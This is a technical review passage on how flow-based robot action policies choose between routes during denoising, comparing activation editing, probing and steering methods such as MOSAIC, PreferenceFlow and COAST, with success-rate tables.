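Suppose an activation carries evidence from the camera image for going left, and an edit strengthens it enough to lower the network's log-odds for right by 3. For the chunk in the table, applying the edit in three consecutive passes sends the chunk left if the edit starts at pass 4 or earlier, but not if it starts later. Applying it in passes 8 to 10 has practically no effect on the finished action, because the noisy chunk already supplies log-odds of at least 41 for right.

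A researcher who tried only those last three passes would conclude that the activation is irrelevant to the route, even though it could have determined the route earlier. The cut-off also depends on the strength of the edit. An edit that lowers the log-odds by 10 works in windows that start as late as pass 6. A null result from late passes is therefore informative only alongside the result of the same edit at earlier passes.

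A different kind of edit gives nearly the opposite pattern. Copying a late-layer activation from a left-going run into a right-going one may replace the network's prediction outright, with â = −2 instead of +2. If this happens in a single pass, the chunk still finishes on the right for any of the first eight passes, but on the left for pass 9 or 10. This is because each step moves the chunk a fraction 0.1/(1−τ) of the way to the prediction, which is a tenth in pass 1, half in pass 9 and all of it in pass 10. Success in the last pass shows that the edit can overwrite the output, but it is weak evidence that the activation normally selects the route.

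### What steering methods reveal about timing

The same trade-off applies to steering. Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOSAIC* that estimates of the final action are unreliable early in denoising, so a method that ranks candidates by these estimates may discard good ones. Ranking later, when the estimates are reliable, leaves few steps in which to revise earlier decisions.

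Their solution is to score only finished outputs. They collect the starting noise x_T and every later random draw δ into one input,

u = (x_T, δ_T, …, δ_1),

which makes even a stochastic sampler a fixed function from u to a finished output. The method samples many values of u, scores the results, and shifts the sampling distribution towards the inputs that scored well. It groups the finished outputs by mode and updates each group separately, to avoid averaging across modes.

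On a navigation task with eight denoising steps and obstacles absent from training, the methods compared as follows.

| Method | What it scores | Success | Unique solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | Nothing | 13.8% | 99.2% |
| Feynman–Kac steering | Estimates during denoising | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| Path-space MPPI | Finished outputs, one group | 45.8% | 98.4% |
| MOSAIC | Finished outputs, grouped by mode | 80.7% | 99.5% |

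Feynman–Kac steering repeatedly copies promising candidates and drops the rest. Its loss of variety is consistent with the warning about early estimates, but repeated copying reduces variety even when the estimates are good. The methods in the last two rows differ more in grouping than in timing, because both wait for finished outputs. MOSAIC also penalises outputs that look unlike the training data, but it still succeeded in 67.2% of cases without that penalty.

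Bodmer and colleagues did not test which parts of u matter most, but their formulation makes such a test easy. A researcher could take a left-going and a right-going run from the same observation, swap only the starting noise or only the noise drawn at one step, and see whether the routes also swap.

*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) intervenes during denoising instead. A vision-language model writes a reward function for the task, and the sampler adds the gradient of this reward to the network's prediction at every step. A second term pushes the candidate chunks apart so that they don't all fall into one mode. The paper's text limits this repulsion to the early steps, but its published algorithm applies it at every step.

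Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PreferenceFlow*, also steer at every step, with a score learned from human corrections. VLS evaluates its reward on the noisy chunk, whereas PreferenceFlow first extrapolates to an estimate of the finished action,

â = x + (1−τ) · v_θ(x, τ, o),

and takes the gradient there. Both choices have difficulties early on. At flow time 0.1, the noise in a 32-number chunk has a typical length of about 5, while the modes lie only 0.2 from the midpoint, so a reward computed on the noisy chunk responds mostly to noise. *DynaGuide* (2025), which guides a diffusion policy with a learned model of the robot's surroundings, worked much less well when that model had never seen noisy actions in training. An extrapolated estimate avoids the noise, but in the first pass an ideal network predicts the average action for every starting noise. The gradient is then the same for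 all chunks, and the score may be judging an action that no demonstrator would take.

Neither group compared guidance at different steps. Liu and colleagues' ablation removed whole components. Success fell almost to zero without the reward gradient but fell much less without repulsion or resampling, so the gradient matters somewhere in denoising.

In four precision insertion tasks, PreferenceFlow succeeded in 90.5% of trials, compared with 69% for the unsteered policy. Tang and colleagues also generated five complete chunks and executed the one with the highest score, which succeeded in 92%, so the gain didn't require intervening during denoising. This reranking can change the route only if the policy already produces the other mode. With five samples, a mode with a 20% share appears at least once 67% of the time, but one with a 2.4% share, like the rarer direction in the Push-T policies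 of Zhang and colleagues, appears only 11% of the time.

### How training distributes practice across the steps

A flow policy uses the same network for every denoising pass, but its training may not cover all noise levels equally. *AdaVLA* describes drawing the flow time uniformly. *Flowing With Purpose* (Machado, Chapin and colleagues, 2026) follows π0 and draws it from a Beta distribution that favours noisier samples. *LaMP* (2026) specifies Beta(1.5, 1), whose density, 1.5·√t, favours values near 1.

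If 1 is the noise end, this distribution places 46% of training examples before the two-peak threshold for D = 2, compared with 33% under uniform sampling. The noisiest tenth of the range receives 15% of the examples and the cleanest tenth 3%. If 0 is the noise end, those two shares swap, and 19% of examples come before the threshold. The distribution's name therefore doesn't show which passes received more training unless the noise end is also known.

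The loss also weights flow times unequally. The network predicts a velocity, and an error e in the predicted clean action corresponds to a velocity error of e/(1−τ). Under uniform sampling, training therefore penalises the same squared error in the predicted action 81 times as heavily at flow time 0.9 as at 0.1. Sampling from Beta(1.5, 1), with 1 as the noise end, reduces that ratio to 27. Training more on noisy chunks could help the network separate the modes at the right time, but might leave its late features less well developed. Late inputs are also easier to interpret, so a difference between passes is not enough to show an effect of training. A direct test would be to train two policies that differ only in how they sample the flow time, then repeat the sweep on both.

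Some training methods move the choice out of denoising. Machado and colleagues replace the single Gaussian start with a library of learned distributions, because sending neighbouring noise samples to distant modes makes the velocity field hard to learn. An encoder selects the most probable type of motion from the observation, and the policy draws its starting noise from the matching distribution. Success on four real-robot tasks rose from 63.3% to 86.7%. If left and right count as different types of motion, the choice between them happens in the encoder and is always the same for a given observation. In MOSS, whoever runs the policy can still choose the source.

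### Probing and steering the network's activations

*DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) probed SmolVLA, a small flow-based vision-language-action model, at different denoising steps on simulated object-handling tasks. It trained linear classifiers to separate the activations behind the model's fastest and slowest movements. In the network that generates the actions, accuracy was already above 93% in the deeper layers at the first step (step 0) and close to 100% in every layer at later steps. In the vision-language backbone, accuracy peaked at 87%.

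At step 0 the chunk is pure noise, so the probes' early accuracy probably comes mostly from the observation. A robot far from an object tends to move fast, and one about to grasp it tends to move slowly. Khayatan and colleagues pooled many moments from many rollouts and kept only the extremes of the speed range, which makes the classes easier to separate. A study of route choice would need left and right labels for a fixed observation. High accuracy at step 0 would then mean that the network had combined the starting noise with the scene.

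High probe accuracy at a late denoising step is a poor reason to choose that step for steering. Khayatan and colleagues found that a linear classifier separated fast from slow activations perfectly at step 8, but shifting the fast activations along the classifier's direction did not reproduce the distribution of the slow ones. They therefore learn a separate mapping between the two distributions for a given layer and denoising step. On long tasks, steering with this mapping slowed the robot, but the success rate fell from 96% to 90%.

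In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether each denoising step needs its own intervention. They recorded activations in successful and failed rollouts, then built a filter that keeps the directions prominent in successes and weakens those shared with failures. They compared two versions that both act at every step, one using a single filter fitted to the pooled activations from all steps and the other using a separate filter for each step.

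| Policy and simulated benchmark | Unsteered | One shared filter | One filter per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 76% | 80% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 94% | 94% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 45% | 46% |

Miao and colleagues conclude that separate filters help mainly on long tasks. The evidence is thin, since separate filters lead by four points on LIBERO-10 and the shared filter leads by the same margin for GR00T. Sharing a filter appears to do little harm when the goal is a higher success rate. The researchers also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as combinations of a few learned features, and this raised Diffusion Policy's success rate to 42%.

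*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) also treats the steps separately. It studies Cosmos-Policy, which denoises an action chunk together with predicted future camera images. The method collects activations from all 28 blocks at five denoising steps and fits a separate 64-dimensional description for each block and step. It does not steer the outputs for the action chunk, so any effect on the route would be indirect.

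Filters and vectors built from successful and failed rollouts can also unintentionally encode the route. *RoboIRS* (2026), which raised π0.5's success under changed conditions from 44.4% to 66.2%, also derives its steering vectors this way. Suppose a policy goes left and right equally often but succeeds in 90% of left-going runs and 50% of right-going ones. Then 64% of its successes go left but only 17% of its failures do, so a direction that separates success from failure partly separates left from right. A researcher studying the choice of route would have to label rollouts by route and compare successful left-going runs with successful right-going ones. Applying the resulting intervention for a few denoising passes at a time would then show when it can change the route. Neither version of COAST's filter can show this because both act throughout denoising.
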